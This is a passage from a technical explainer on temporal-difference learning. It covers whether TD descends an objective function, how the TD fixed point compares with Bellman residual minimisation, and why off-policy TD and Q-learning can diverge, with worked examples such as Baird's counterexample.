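The squared distance to θ* falls at the rate 2F and cannot go below zero, so the average of F over a run of length T is at most ‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/(2T), where θ₀ is the starting point. Because F is convex, the same bound holds for F at the average of the parameters visited. Sampling noise weakens the rate from 1/T to 1/√T in Liu and Olshevsky's theorem, which also assumes that the algorithm keeps the parameters inside a bounded region.

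Liu and Olshevsky's bound limits F itself and has no factor of 1/(1 − γ), so the differences between the values of states do not become harder to learn as γ approaches 1. The average value over all states does become harder to learn, whatever the algorithm. It equals the average reward divided by 1 − γ, so any error in the estimated average reward is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). Liu and Olshevsky therefore propose using TD to learn the differences and using the average reward to estimate the average value separately.

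Gradient splitting also applies to TD(λ). The corresponding function adds Dirichlet norms for changes over two, three and more steps, with weights that depend on λ. At λ = 1 only the mean squared error remains, which is consistent with the fact that TD(1) is true gradient descent.

Later work uses F much like a loss. *A Robust Õ(1/√T) Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) calls F in a sense the "correct" potential function for TD(0), and proves a similar rate without confining the parameters. In *Closing the gap between SVRG and TD-SVRG with Gradient Splitting*, Mustafin, Olshevsky and Paschalidis (2022) start from a problem raised in an earlier paper, that TD has no objective function to relate its updates to. They wanted to combine TD with SVRG, which reduces sampling noise by comparing each update with the one the same sample would give at an older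 reference point. Using F as the objective, they obtain the convergence rate that SVRG has in convex optimisation. On random problems with 400 states and six features, their theory requires a batch size of about 3,200, compared with 5.4 million for an earlier noise-reduced version of TD.

F is still not always a Lyapunov function. In the example with the slow second estimate, F rises from 0.27 to 0.31 over the same 6 units of time. For a given V₂, F is smallest when V₁ is 0.45V₂, but TD moves V₁ towards 0.9V₂. Liu and Olshevsky write that TD is, on average, attempting to minimise F. More precisely, F is the speed at which the distance to the fixed point shrinks, and this speed must eventually reach zero but can increase on the way.

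### Splitting without a discount factor

In some problems, the goal is to maximise the average reward per step, without discounting. The value of a state is then its relative value, the expected total by which future rewards from that state exceed the long-run average. The Bellman equation alone does not determine these values, because it still holds after adding the same constant to all of them. The discounted F has the same weakness as γ approaches 1, because only its Dirichlet term remains.

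Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning*, add a term to the TD update that pulls the average relative value towards zero. They show that the new expected update is a gradient splitting of

‖Φ(θ − θ*)‖²_Dir + (dᵀΦ(θ − θ*))²

where d is the vector of long-run state shares. The squared average error fixes the level that the Dirichlet norm leaves open. The algorithm then converges to a single answer, both with a table and with linear features, whereas the limit in several earlier analyses could depend on the particular run.

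The correction contains a product of two averages. An unbiased estimate of that product needs two independent samples, so the algorithm follows two separate copies of the Markov chain. The number of samples it needs grows with the square of the problem's condition number, a measure of how hard the problem is numerically, whereas for previous methods of comparable simplicity it grew with the fourth power. Tian and colleagues also give a version that needs only one chain and replaces one of the samples with a running average of past features, but the number of samples in its guarantee again grows with the fourth power.

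### The rotational part

The reason F can rise becomes clearer when we again split A into its symmetric part S = ½(A + Aᵀ) and its antisymmetric part K = A − S. The update is then

g(θ) = −S(θ − θ*) − K(θ − θ*)

The term with S is steepest descent on ½F. The term with K is always perpendicular to θ − θ*, since xᵀKx = 0 for every x. On its own, it would keep moving the parameters around θ* at a constant distance. But the level curves of F are usually ellipses, so this circular motion crosses them, increasing F on some stretches and decreasing it on others.

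In *Gradient Flow Approximations in Temporal Difference Learning*, Neshaei Moghaddam and Gharesifard split the tabular matrix D(I − γP) in the same way for nonlinear estimates. The symmetric part still gives a gradient, now of a weighted squared error between V_θ and the true values. But the antisymmetric part acts on the parameters through the derivatives of V_θ, which vary with θ. Its contribution to the update may therefore no longer be perpendicular to the direction of the solution, so the convergence proof for the linear case does not apply.

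Neshaei Moghaddam and Gharesifard then ask when TD is at least close to a gradient flow. They assume that the antisymmetric part is proportional to a small number h, and look for a change of coordinates that makes the departure from a gradient flow of order h² instead of h. For linear estimates, such coordinates exist whenever the symmetric part ΦᵀD(I − γP)Φ has no repeated eigenvalues. With typical numbers, their stability analysis then works for h up to about 0.22 instead of 0.1. For nonlinear estimates, the coordinates must satisfy a system of partial differential equations that usually has no solution, although they construct an example in which it does.

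The method fails on the full three-state cycle, even for a table. The symmetric part has a repeated eigenvalue of about 0.48, and the rotation takes place entirely within the corresponding plane. No change of coordinates can remove the rotation, because changing coordinates doesn't change the eigenvalues of the update.

### Changing how distance is measured

So far "gradient" has meant the ordinary Euclidean gradient. But the direction of steepest descent on a function L is the one in which L falls most per unit of length, so it depends on how we measure length. Let a symmetric positive definite matrix M(θ) define the squared length of a small step v as vᵀM(θ)v. The direction of steepest descent is then −M⁻¹∇L, the negative of what machine learning researchers call the natural gradient. M can vary with θ, and mathematicians call it a Riemannian metric.

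Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012) prove in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* that if a system strictly lowers some function L wherever it is moving, then away from its rest points it is steepest descent on L under a suitable metric. On-policy linear TD strictly lowers ‖θ − θ*‖², so it is gradient descent if any metric is allowed. Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, extend the idea to a broad class of learning rules that improve some measure of performance, and see it as support for the view that the gradient is fundamental to all learning.

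The construction shows how little the theorem requires. Let y = −∇L, and suppose that yᵀg is positive, so that the update g makes an angle of less than 90° with the direction of steepest descent. Choose vectors uᵢ that span everything perpendicular to g, and set

M = yyᵀ/(yᵀg) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ

Multiplying M by g removes the sum and leaves y, so g = M⁻¹y = −M⁻¹∇L. M is positive definite because a vector perpendicular to every uᵢ must be a multiple of g, and g is not perpendicular to y.

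We can build the metric M at a point only if we already know the TD update g there, whereas an ordinary loss lets us compute an update we did not already know. The same TD update is also steepest descent on every other function that it strictly lowers, each with its own metric.

For linear updates, saying that the learner reduces some quadratic function only means that it converges. By a classical theorem of Lyapunov, some weighted squared distance to the fixed point always falls exactly when all eigenvalues of A have positive real parts, which is also the condition for the expected update to converge from every starting point. *Almost Sure Convergence of Differential Temporal Difference Learning* (2026) applies this theorem to an average-reward version of TD.

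The theorem of Bárta, Chill and Fašangová also excludes the fixed point, which matters for TD. Suppose a continuous metric included θ*, and L had continuous second derivatives. Very close to θ*, the equation Mg = −∇L would become MA = H, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ*. Then A = M⁻¹H, and the product of a positive definite symmetric matrix and another symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues. Bárta's *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* uses this argument to show that no such metric exists around a fixed point with complex eigenvalues, for any such L.

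The result applies to the full three-state cycle because the cycle has a complex pair of eigenvalues. Let L be half the squared distance to the true values, and suppose the three estimates average zero. The update then points about 28° away from the straight line to the true values. By a formula of Shoji and colleagues, even the least distorted metric must weight squared length 2.8 times as heavily in one direction as in another. This metric depends on the direction of the estimates from the true values but not on their distance, so it turns with the estimates as they spiral inwards and never approaches a limit.

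When A is asymmetric but has real eigenvalues, the expected TD update can still be gradient descent under a suitable metric. *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional* (Brooks and Maas, 2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for such a metric to exist and be smooth, including at the fixed point. For on-policy linear TD, some function L meets these conditions exactly when A has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors. The example with the slow second estimate qualifies, with eigenvalues of 1/3 and 1/300. In the coordinates w = V₁ − (10/11)V₂ and V₂, its expected update is ordinary gradient descent on w²/6 + V₂²/600. Whether this learner has an objective therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, while the full cycle has none in any smooth coordinates.

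Brooks and Maas also describe a parallel outside learning. As a Markov chain runs in continuous time, the relative entropy between its current distribution and its long-run distribution always falls. But the distribution follows a gradient flow of relative entropy, under some metric, only if the chain is reversible.

### Which of these functions is an objective?

One candidate is the squared size of the expected update, ‖g(θ)‖², which can be estimated from transitions and rewards alone, without knowing the solution. On-policy linear TD also reduces ‖g(θ)‖², because its rate of change, −2gᵀAg, is negative whenever g is not zero. In the example with the slow second estimate, it falls from 0.024 to 0.001 while F and the mean squared value error both rise.

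But every update has such a function, and every zero of the update minimises it, because a squared size cannot be negative. This includes zeros that the update moves away from. If we reverse the sign of every TD step, the parameters move away from θ*, but ‖g‖² and its minimum stay the same. So ‖g‖² shows where the parameters could settle, but not whether they will approach those points. Gradient TD methods are designed to descend a weighted version of ‖g‖², but they are different algorithms from TD.

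The squared distance to θ* does distinguish TD from its reverse, but we can write it down only after finding θ*. Anything that moves steadily closer to its final position reduces its distance to that position, so this function does not explain why TD ends at θ*. It also depends on the scale of the features, as the example with V₂ = θ₂/10 shows.

F has a better claim, because on a reversible chain TD really does descend ½F. In that case, ½F equals

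½θᵀAθ − bᵀθ

plus a constant. The solution has dropped out of the formula, and one can estimate what remains from data. Ollivier's function, which refers to the true values, reduces to the same expression for linear estimates, apart from a constant. Minimising this expression gives Aθ = b, so someone who did not know the answer could find it in this way.

The delivery robot's chain is not reversible, and the natural substitute for the formula gives the wrong values. The substitute replaces A with its symmetric part S, giving ½θᵀSθ − bᵀθ. Its minimum satisfies Sθ = b, which gives values of 2/5 for the depot, 2/5 for the road and 6/5 for the customer. The correct values are 2/7, 4/7 and 8/7. The substitute gives the depot and the road the same value because S is the same whichever way the robot travels round the loop. Its values would be correct for a robot that chose its direction at random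 at every step.

F has its minimum at θ* only because θ* is part of its definition. F also leaves out K, which contains the information about TD's direction of travel. F can therefore be called an objective when the chain is reversible. Otherwise, it is better described as a measure of how fast TD approaches θ*, which the Bellman equation and the features determine.

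## Where does TD learning settle, and how does that differ from minimising the Bellman residual?

When a learner has one table entry per state, the TD fixed point is the true value function. Most learners have far fewer parameters than states, so their estimates cannot all be right. The TD fixed point is then an approximation, and minimising the Bellman residual generally gives a different one.

### The projected Bellman equation

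Suppose the delivery robot's sensors give the same reading at the depot and on the road. The learner then has one estimate, u, for both places and another, v, for the customer. The true values are 2/7 for the depot, 4/7 for the road and 8/7 for the customer, so the mean squared value error is smallest at u = 3/7 and v = 8/7.

TD settles at different values. An update at the depot moves u towards ½u, and an update at the road moves it towards ½v. These updates are equally frequent, so u settles at the average of the two targets, ½(½u + ½v). At the customer, v settles at 1 + ½u. Solving the two equations gives u = 2/5 and v = 6/5.

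The general rule uses the Bellman operator T, which replaces every estimate with its expected one-step target:

TV = R + γPV

The operator maps TD's estimates (2/5, 2/5, 6/5) to (1/5, 3/5, 6/5). The learner cannot represent this result, because the first two entries differ. The nearest estimates it can represent replace both entries with their average, which is again 2/5.

For linear estimates, the matrix Π = Φ(ΦᵀDΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀD finds the nearest representable value function, with distance measured by ‖·‖_D. The TD fixed point is the solution of

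V = ΠTV

which is the projected Bellman equation. It follows directly from setting the expected update to zero. Since g(θ) = ΦᵀD(TV − V), the update vanishes when the Bellman residual TV − V is perpendicular to every feature, and a vector perpendicular to every feature projects to zero.

With three states, a value function is a point in three-dimensional space. With two features, the learner can represent only the points on a plane. The operator T moves a point off the plane, and Π projects it straight back onto the plane. The TD fixed point is the point that returns to where it started, however far T moved it from the plane.

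### Minimising the residual itself

Only the true value function has a Bellman residual of zero in every state, which suggests a more direct approach. We can choose the parameters that minimise

J(θ) = ½‖TV_θ − V_θ‖²_D

In the picture, this is the point on the plane that T moves the shortest distance in any direction. Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point*, relates the two criteria by Pythagoras's theorem:

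‖TV − V‖²_D = ‖ΠTV − V‖²_D + ‖TV − ΠTV‖²_D

The first term on the right is the squared projected Bellman error, which is zero at the TD fixed point. The second is the squared height of the drop. Minimising the residual minimises their sum, so the solution may have some projected error but a smaller height than at the TD fixed point.

For the robot with the poor sensors, the squared residuals at the three places add up to 0.08 at the TD fixed point. The smallest possible total is about 0.071, at u = 3/7 and v = 8/7. These values are also the best estimates available, so minimising the residual gives better estimates than TD in this example.

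Lee and Yang (2026), in *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control*, credit Baird with the first algorithm to perform gradient descent on this objective. Baird's residual-gradient algorithm, published in 1995, has the expected update

Σ d(s) E[δ | s] (∇V(s) − γE[∇V(s′) | s])

This restores the term that TD drops. In *A Unified View of TD Algorithms*, Loth and Preux call the two expressions the "fixed-point gradient" and the "Bellman-residual gradient", although only the second is, in general, the gradient of a function. Because residual-gradient methods have a true objective, they converge to a local minimum under mild conditions, even with neural networks and off-policy data, as *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes.

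### Why one sample is not enough

The residual-gradient update multiplies two averages over the next state. With a single sampled transition, a learner can compute only the product for that transition, and averaging such products generally doesn't give the product of the two averages.

In a simple example, a process starts in state A and moves to B or C with equal probability and no reward. B leads to the end with a reward of 1, and C leads to the end with a reward of 0. Without discounting, the true values are ½ for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. A learner with a table could represent these values exactly, and the Bellman residual would be zero.

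If the learner uses the same transition in both factors, however, it descends ½E[δ²] instead of J. For any state s,

E[δ² | s] = (E[δ | s])² + Var(δ | s)

The variance penalises the learner for giving B and C different values, even though their true values differ. At the true values, the TD error on leaving A is ½ or −½, so the squared errors in an episode add up to ¼. Moving B down to ¾ and C up to ¼ makes every TD error ¼ in size and reduces the total to 1/8, so the learner settles at these wrong values.

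Bertsekas proposed drawing two independent next states from the same starting state, one for the TD error and the other for the gradient, so that the product of the error and the gradient has the correct average. This is easy in a simulator that can return to an earlier state, but a robot in the world usually gets only one next state. Researchers call the need for a second sample the double-sampling problem. It disappears in a deterministic environment, where both draws would be the same. TD does not have the problem, because its update contains only one average over the next state.

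### When a smaller residual gives worse values

Now suppose the random choice happens before the episode begins. Half of all episodes start in state A1, which always leads to B, and the other half start in A2, which always leads to C. The learner cannot distinguish A1 from A2 and has one estimate, V(A), for both. B and C each have their own estimate and the same rewards as before.

Every transition is now deterministic, so one sample is enough and the residual-gradient algorithm really does minimise the Bellman residual. The results are:

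| | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | Squared residual per episode | Squared value error per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Residual minimisation | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 5/16 |

The shared estimate for A1 and A2 can't be right for both, since their true values are 1 and 0. TD confines the error to that estimate. Residual minimisation spreads it to the later state B, because lowering V(B) makes the successive predictions at A1 and B agree better. V(B) is then wrong even though B has its own parameter and the same reward always follows it.

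The distortion can change decisions. Suppose an agent can choose between B and another state with a guaranteed reward of 0.8. It correctly chooses B if it uses TD's estimates, but takes the 0.8 if it estimates B's value as ¾.

Scherrer describes a general version of this case. Suppose a group of states leads only to states within the group, and the learner can represent any values for them. TD gets their values exactly right, however badly the features describe the states that lead into the group. Residual minimisation makes these values less accurate to reduce the residuals at the states that lead into the group. Scherrer points out that this loss of accuracy can have dramatic consequences for control, since decisions depend on future costs.

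Why neither method always wins is clearer if we write both conditions in terms of the value error e = V^π − V_θ. The Bellman residual equals (I − γP)e, and the conditions are:

- smallest value error: ΦᵀDe = 0
- TD fixed point: ΦᵀD(I − γP)e = 0
- smallest residual: Φᵀ(I − γP)ᵀD(I − γP)e = 0

If the features can represent the true values, e = 0 satisfies all three conditions. Otherwise, the first condition gives the orthogonal projection of the true value function onto the representable space, and the other two give what Scherrer calls oblique projections. Making those two orthogonal would require the inverse of I − γP, and anyone who had that inverse could compute the true values directly.

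### Why data may not determine the residual

A learner that sees only features and rewards cannot tell, from any amount of data, whether the random choice came before A or after it. In both versions of the example, half of the episodes consist of A, then B, then a reward of 1, and the other half consist of A, then C, then a reward of 0.

Yet the Bellman residual is smallest when B and C have values of 1 and 0 in the first version, and ¾ and ¼ in the second. No algorithm that receives only these data can find the minimum in both cases, and in this sense the Bellman residual is not learnable.

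Double sampling avoids the difficulty only if the simulator returns to the same underlying state, so that restarting from A1 always leads to B. If the simulator can restart from any state that looks like A, the next state may be B or C, and the learner solves the first version of the problem instead.

The squared value error also depends on the hidden states. With estimates of ½, 1 and 0, it is zero in the first version and ¼ per episode in the second. But the same estimates minimise it in both versions, and the learner can find them by comparing its estimates with the returns it observes, as a Monte Carlo learner does.

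The TD fixed point is learnable too, because it depends only on A = E[φ(φ − γφ′)ᵀ] and b = E[rφ], which are averages of observable quantities. Here φ and φ′ are the features before and after a transition. Two processes that produce the same data therefore have the same TD fixed point.

The argument holds only if the learner cannot see the underlying state. A learner that records the state and uses coarse features only to save parameters can in principle estimate the residual, but it then has to model the transitions in finer detail than its value function uses.

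### How far the fixed point can be from the best estimate

With on-policy data, a short argument limits how much worse TD can be than the best representable estimate. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, the conference version of their convergence paper, already included an error bound. The proof starts from

V^π − V_θ* = (V^π − ΠV^π) + (ΠV^π − V_θ*)

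The first bracket is the smallest possible error. Since V^π satisfies the Bellman equation and V_θ* the projected one, the second bracket equals γΠP(V^π − V_θ*). Projection never increases length, and with on-policy data neither does P. The second bracket is therefore at most γ times as long as the whole error. Adding the lengths gives

‖V^π − V_θ*‖_D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) × ‖V^π − ΠV^π‖_D

The two brackets are perpendicular, so Pythagoras's theorem gives a tighter bound, with a factor of 1/√(1 − γ²), the form that Scherrer quotes. At γ = 0.99, this reduces the factor from 100 to about 7.1. For the robot with the poor sensors, the tighter bound is 1.15 times the best error, and the actual error is 1.06 times the best.

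Both factors grow without limit as γ approaches 1. TD can then do badly even on-policy, as Bertsekas's undiscounted 50-state countdown shows. In the version described in an earlier section, TD(0) gives the weight the wrong sign, and its root-mean-square value error is about 56. TD(1) finds the best weight and has an error of 7, while residual minimisation sets the weight to zero and has an error of about 28.

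Bertsekas also gives a less contrived version in which the only cost is 1, on the final step, so the remaining cost from every state is 1. From state 50, TD(0) predicts 0.04 and residual minimisation predicts exactly 1. TD(0) weights the error on leaving state i by i, so it gives the last step almost no weight, whereas residual minimisation weights all 50 errors equally. Bertsekas reports that the residual method also did substantially better on some random problems, but describes these experiments as limited.

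With off-policy data, P can lengthen a vector and the proof breaks down. Scherrer demonstrates the result with two states. State 1 leads to state 2, and state 2 leads to itself. The features are 1 and 2, and each state supplies half the data, although in the long run the process spends all its time in state 2. If the only reward is 1 in state 2 and γ = 0.8, the estimates are as follows:

| | State 1 | State 2 |
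|---|---|---|
| True values | 4 | 5 |
| Best representable | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| TD fixed point | 10 | 20 |
| Smallest residual | 0.77 | 1.54 |

Neither method does well, but TD does much worse, and its estimates go to infinity as γ approaches 5/6. In this example, the ratio of each method's error to the best possible error does not depend on the rewards. We can therefore choose rewards that make the best possible error arbitrarily small, and still make TD's error large by choosing γ close enough to 5/6.

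Kolter (2011), in *The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD*, states that under arbitrary off-policy sampling, the error of the TD solution has no bound, even when the features can represent the true values well. But Kolter also identifies a convex set of state distributions, including some off-policy ones, for which guarantees similar to the on-policy one hold, and gives an algorithm that reweights the samples to bring their distribution into that set.

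Residual minimisation has a guarantee for any data that cover every state. Scherrer gives it as

‖V^π − V_θ‖_D ≤ √C/(1 − γ) × ‖TV_θ − V_θ‖_D

C is large when transitions often lead to states that are rare in the data. If N states appear equally often in the data, C can be as large as N. For 10,000 states and γ = 0.99, the factor in the bound can reach 10,000, so the error is limited but may still be large.

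### How often each method wins

Scherrer ran simulations on random chains of 2 to 30 states to see what happens outside hand-picked examples. In each state, the process either stays or moves to the next one, and the last state is absorbing. For each combination of chain length and number of features, Scherrer paired 20 random chains with 20 random sets of features and state weights, at four discount factors from 0.9 to 0.999.

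TD had a smaller value error than residual minimisation in more than half of the problems, whatever the size of the chain and the number of features. But the average ratio of TD's error to residual minimisation's was above 1, because the gap between them was larger when TD did worse. Scherrer concludes that TD is usually slightly better but riskier.

An average ratio above 1 is weak evidence by itself, since ratios of 2 and ½ favour each method equally but average 1.25. Scherrer's comparison of each method's error with the best possible error is more convincing. TD's average error has sharp spikes, which Scherrer attributes to numerical instability, while residual minimisation's average error varies smoothly.

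Scherrer drew the state weights at random, so the simulations concern off-policy learning. On-policy weighting would put all the weight on the absorbing state in the long run. The spikes are therefore not evidence against TD with on-policy data, where the bound above rules them out at any fixed discount factor.

For each method, Scherrer also derived the tightest error bound that does not depend on the rewards, hoping to use these bounds to choose a method in advance. They helped little with this choice unless there were almost as many features as states. Increasing λ is another way to reduce the risk. Scherrer notes that TD(λ) becomes stable for λ close to 1 and gives the best approximation at λ = 1, although the returns are then usually noisy.

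### A small residual can hide a large error

Even without aliased states, the Bellman residual is a poor guide to the size of the value error. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) attribute this partly to errors cancelling between the two sides of the Bellman equation.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and every estimate is 100 too high. Each target is then 99 too high, so each residual is 1 in size. Now suppose the process alternates between two states, with one estimate 1 too high and the other 1 too low. The residuals are 1.99 in size, almost twice as large, although the value errors are a hundred times smaller. Picking the set of estimates with the smaller Bellman residuals would therefore pick the less accurate set.

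Incomplete data are a second cause. If the data include a transition into a state but none out of it, that state's estimate has no target, and many value functions fit the data with zero Bellman residual.

Suppose the only transition in the robot's data is its departure from the customer for the depot, with a reward of 1. If all estimates start at zero and γ = ½, TD raises V(C) to 1 and leaves V(A) at 0. The residual-gradient algorithm also lowers V(A), and stops at V(C) = 0.8 and V(A) = −0.4. The residual on the data is zero in both cases, but the true values are 8/7 and 2/7, so TD's estimates are closer for both places. The data contain no departure from the depot, so TD leaves the depot's estimate unchanged, while the residual-gradient algorithm moves it away from the true value.

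*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* reports that these problems appear across domains, often in an extreme form, with common algorithms and standard settings. The paper uses them to explain why methods that minimise the Bellman error directly perform poorly, especially off-policy. Part of the criticism also applies to TD, because any estimates with zero residual on all the data are a TD fixed point for those data.

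### Recent attempts to make residuals work

Despite these results, researchers have returned to residual minimisation, mainly because it has an objective that they can analyse. Kang and Jang (2025), in *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization*, study learning from a fixed set of logged data, where the learner cannot go back and sample a second next state. They avoid double sampling with the identity

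x² = maxₕ (2hx − h²)

If x is the average TD error in a state, the right-hand side contains x but not its square, so a single transition gives an unbiased estimate of that side for any fixed h. The learner trains a second function to supply h, or an equivalent quantity, and alternates between improving this function and reducing the residual. This is a minimax problem, but it still has a fixed objective to minimise, the value of the inner maximum.

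Kang and Jang prove that, with n independent samples and T optimisation steps, the excess in this objective falls as 1/n, plus an optimisation error that falls as 1/T. Most earlier guarantees of this kind assumed the learner could solve the problem on its data exactly, whereas this one covers the algorithm people would run. It requires the shape of the objective to meet several conditions that earlier work had linked to wide neural networks.

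The second function, h, must also be able to represent the average value of the next state. If it cannot, the objective underestimates the squared Bellman residual. In the example with A1 and A2, if h had to give both states the same output, the minimum would be TD's solution rather than ¾ and ¼. When h is a linear function of the same features as the value estimate, the inner maximum is the squared projected Bellman error. Gradient-TD algorithms, covered in a later section, perform gradient descent on this error.

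Lee and Yang study how to find the best policy rather than evaluate a fixed one. They minimise the squared residual of the Bellman optimality equation, which Q-learning is designed to solve and which includes a maximum over next actions. The maximum makes the objective non-convex and gives it kinks, but with linear value estimates the objective is quadratic within each region where the best actions stay the same. Lee and Yang prove that a version of gradient descent adapted to the kinks has at least one limit point, and that every limit point is stationary. Under a further condition, a stationary point solves an obliquely projected version of the equation. Projected value iteration, the corresponding method built on TD's fixed-point equation, may fail to converge, and the equation it iterates may have no solution.

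However, a stationary point may not be the global minimum, and even a low residual restricts the action values only loosely. Lee and Yang bound their objective above and below by multiples of the squared distance to the optimal action values. With ten state–action pairs and γ = 0.99, the upper multiple is about four million times the lower one. The method also uses exact averages over next states, so a learner with only sampled transitions would face the double-sampling problem again. Geist and colleagues, whom Lee and Yang cite, compared minimising the residual with maximising value directly and found that the residual was a poor proxy unless the data came from the states that an optimal policy visits.

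### Which criterion to use

For a fixed policy with on-policy data and γ clearly below 1, TD is the better choice. By an argument like the one for TD, the error of residual minimisation is at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the best possible. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 199, compared with 7.1 for TD. Residual minimisation can still do better in particular cases, as it does for the robot with poor sensors, but the learner would have to know the true values to recognise such a case.

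TD is also faster. On the three-state cycle with γ = 0.9, both methods reach the true values when the estimates are stored in a table, but the average error of the three estimates shrinks at a rate of 0.033 under TD and 0.0033 under residual gradient. Residual gradient is slower because its objective contains the factor (1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, TD is 100 times faster.

With off-policy data, minimising the residual is safer than TD if the learner can tell the underlying states apart, the data cover all of them, and there is a deterministic environment, a simulator that can repeat a transition, or a good second function. TD does slightly better in the typical problem, but under these conditions its few extreme errors matter more. If different states look alike to the learner, minimising the residual may give distorted values, and TD or Monte Carlo learning is preferable where it is stable.

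With sparse data, a low Bellman residual is not a good reason to trust either method's estimates. Observed returns are a better check when the data contain long enough trajectories from the policy being evaluated, because an error shared by a prediction and its target can cancel in the residual but not in a comparison with an actual return.

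## Why can TD and Q-learning diverge?

With off-policy data, TD can move away from its fixed point, and its estimates then grow without limit. The previous section's comparison of the fixed point with other solutions left out this possibility.

### One weight and two states

An example with one weight, w, shows how divergence can happen. Suppose a learner estimates the value of one state as w and the value of the next as 2w. The first state always leads to the second, all rewards are zero, and γ = 0.9. The true values are zero, so w = 0 makes both estimates exact.

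If w starts at 10, the two estimates are 10 and 20. On a transition from the first state to the second, the target is 0.9 × 20 = 18 and the TD error is 8. With a step size of 0.1, w rises to 10.8. This also raises the target to 19.44, so the next TD error is 8.64. The TD error is always 0.8w, and each update multiplies w by 1.08. If the learner updates only from the first state, w grows tenfold about every 30 updates. A smaller step size slows the growth but does not stop it.

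Now suppose the episode ends after the second state, and the learner also updates its estimate there. The target is zero, so the TD error is −2w. Since the feature is 2, the update changes w by 0.1 × (−2w) × 2, which reduces it by 40%. If the two updates alternate, each pair multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648, and w shrinks towards zero.

More generally, if a share d of the updates comes from the first state, the expected update is

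g(w) = 0.8dw − 4(1 − d)w = (4.8d − 4)w

and w diverges when d is above 5/6. On-policy data cannot have such a high share, because every visit to the first state leads to a visit to the second, so d is at most ½.

Off-policy data can limit a learner's updates to only some of the states. Suppose there are two states and the second offers two actions. The policy being evaluated always takes one of them, and the policy that collects the data always takes the other. The recorded transitions out of the second state then contain no information about the evaluated policy, so the learner has to discard them, and all its updates come from the first state.

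Asadi and colleagues explain the difference between the two states by comparing how strongly w affects the target and the prediction. In the first state, raising w by 1 raises the target by 1.8 but the prediction by only 1, so the gap between them widens. In the second, the same change raises the prediction by 2 and leaves the target at zero. They also note that some off-policy data are better than on-policy data. If all the updates come from the second state, w shrinks at a rate of 4, compared with 1.6 when the updates are split equally between the two states.

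### How off-policy data removes the protection

On-policy linear TD converges because the matrix A is positive definite, as an earlier section showed. In this example A is the single number 4 − 4.8d, which is negative when d is above 5/6.

The proof relied on the present and next states having the same distribution, so that a change f in the estimates was no larger, on average, at the next states than at the present ones. When all the updates come from the first state, f is x at every present state and 2x at every next state. The discount factor of 0.9 does not offset the doubling, so xᵀAx = x² − 0.9 × 2x² = −0.8x².

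TD can also diverge when the learner updates both states equally often. In Scherrer's example from the previous section, where the second state leads back to itself, A = (5 − 6γ)/2. When γ is above 5/6, a fixed point still exists, but A is negative and TD moves away from it.

Asadi and colleagues consider the cases in between, where the second state ends the episode with probability ε and otherwise repeats. If each state supplies half the data and γ = 0.9, TD converges only if ε is above 1/9. This split stays fixed as ε shrinks, whereas on-policy data would shift toward the second state because each episode would visit it more often. At ε = 1/9, an episode visits the second state nine times on average, so the first state would supply a tenth of the on-policy data.

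Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that no fixed set of shares is safe for every chain. To see why, take any two states that receive updates, and call the one with the larger share state 1 and the other state 2. Suppose almost every transition in the chain leads to state 2, and let the features be 1 for state 1, 2 for state 2 and 0 for all the others. Then A is close to

d₁(1 − 2γ) + 4d₂(1 − γ)

Since d₁ is at least as large as d₂, this is negative for every γ above 5/6. Spreading the updates evenly over all states therefore does not prevent divergence.

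### Baird's counterexample

Baird published the best-known example of divergence in 1995. The version now commonly used has seven states and two actions, and all rewards are zero. One action, usually drawn as a solid line, leads to the seventh state from any state. The other, drawn as a dashed line, leads to one of the first six states with equal probability. The discount factor is 0.99.

The policy being evaluated always takes the solid action. The policy that collects the data takes it one time in seven, and so visits all seven states equally often. To correct for the difference between the policies, the learner multiplies each update by the probability of the action under the evaluated policy divided by its probability under the data-collecting policy. This ratio is 7 for the solid action and 0 for the dashed one. The learner therefore updates only after solid actions, which always lead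 to the seventh state, and on average it updates every state equally often.

The learner has eight weights:

| State | Estimated value |
|---|---|
| Each of the first six (i = 1 to 6) | 2wᵢ + w₈ |
| Seventh | w₇ + 2w₈ |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) emphasises that this value function is only linear. It can also represent any values for the seven states, including the true ones, because the seven feature vectors are linearly independent.

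The usual starting point sets w₇ to 10 and the other weights to 1, so the first six estimates are 3 and the seventh is 12. In each of the first six states, the target is 0.99 × 12 and the TD error is 8.88, so the update raises both wᵢ and w₈. Raising w₈ also raises the target for all six states, because w₈ counts twice in the seventh estimate. This is the same problem as in the one-weight example, except that six states now raise the shared weight. The seventh state's own update lowers w₈ only slightly. Because this state leads to itself, its target is 99% of its estimate, and its TD error is only −0.12.

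The weights also diverge if the learner removes the noise caused by the large ratios by using exact expected updates, computed from the known transition probabilities and applied to all the states at once. With a step size of 0.01, after 1,000 such updates, w₈ is about 335, the first six weights are about 114, and w₇ has fallen to about 7. All seven estimates are above 500, although every true value is zero.

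Changing only the share of updates each state receives can restore convergence. If the seventh state receives more than about 86% of the updates and the other six divide the rest equally, all the estimates go to zero. An agent following the evaluated policy would spend almost all its time in the seventh state.

Q-learning can diverge in the same way. With one action per state, it is the same as TD(0), so the one-weight example applies. With several actions, it is off-policy whenever the learner explores, and its weights also diverge on examples like Baird's.

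### The deadly triad

These examples combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which researchers call the deadly triad. Removing any one of the three makes the estimates converge, or at least keeps them finite.

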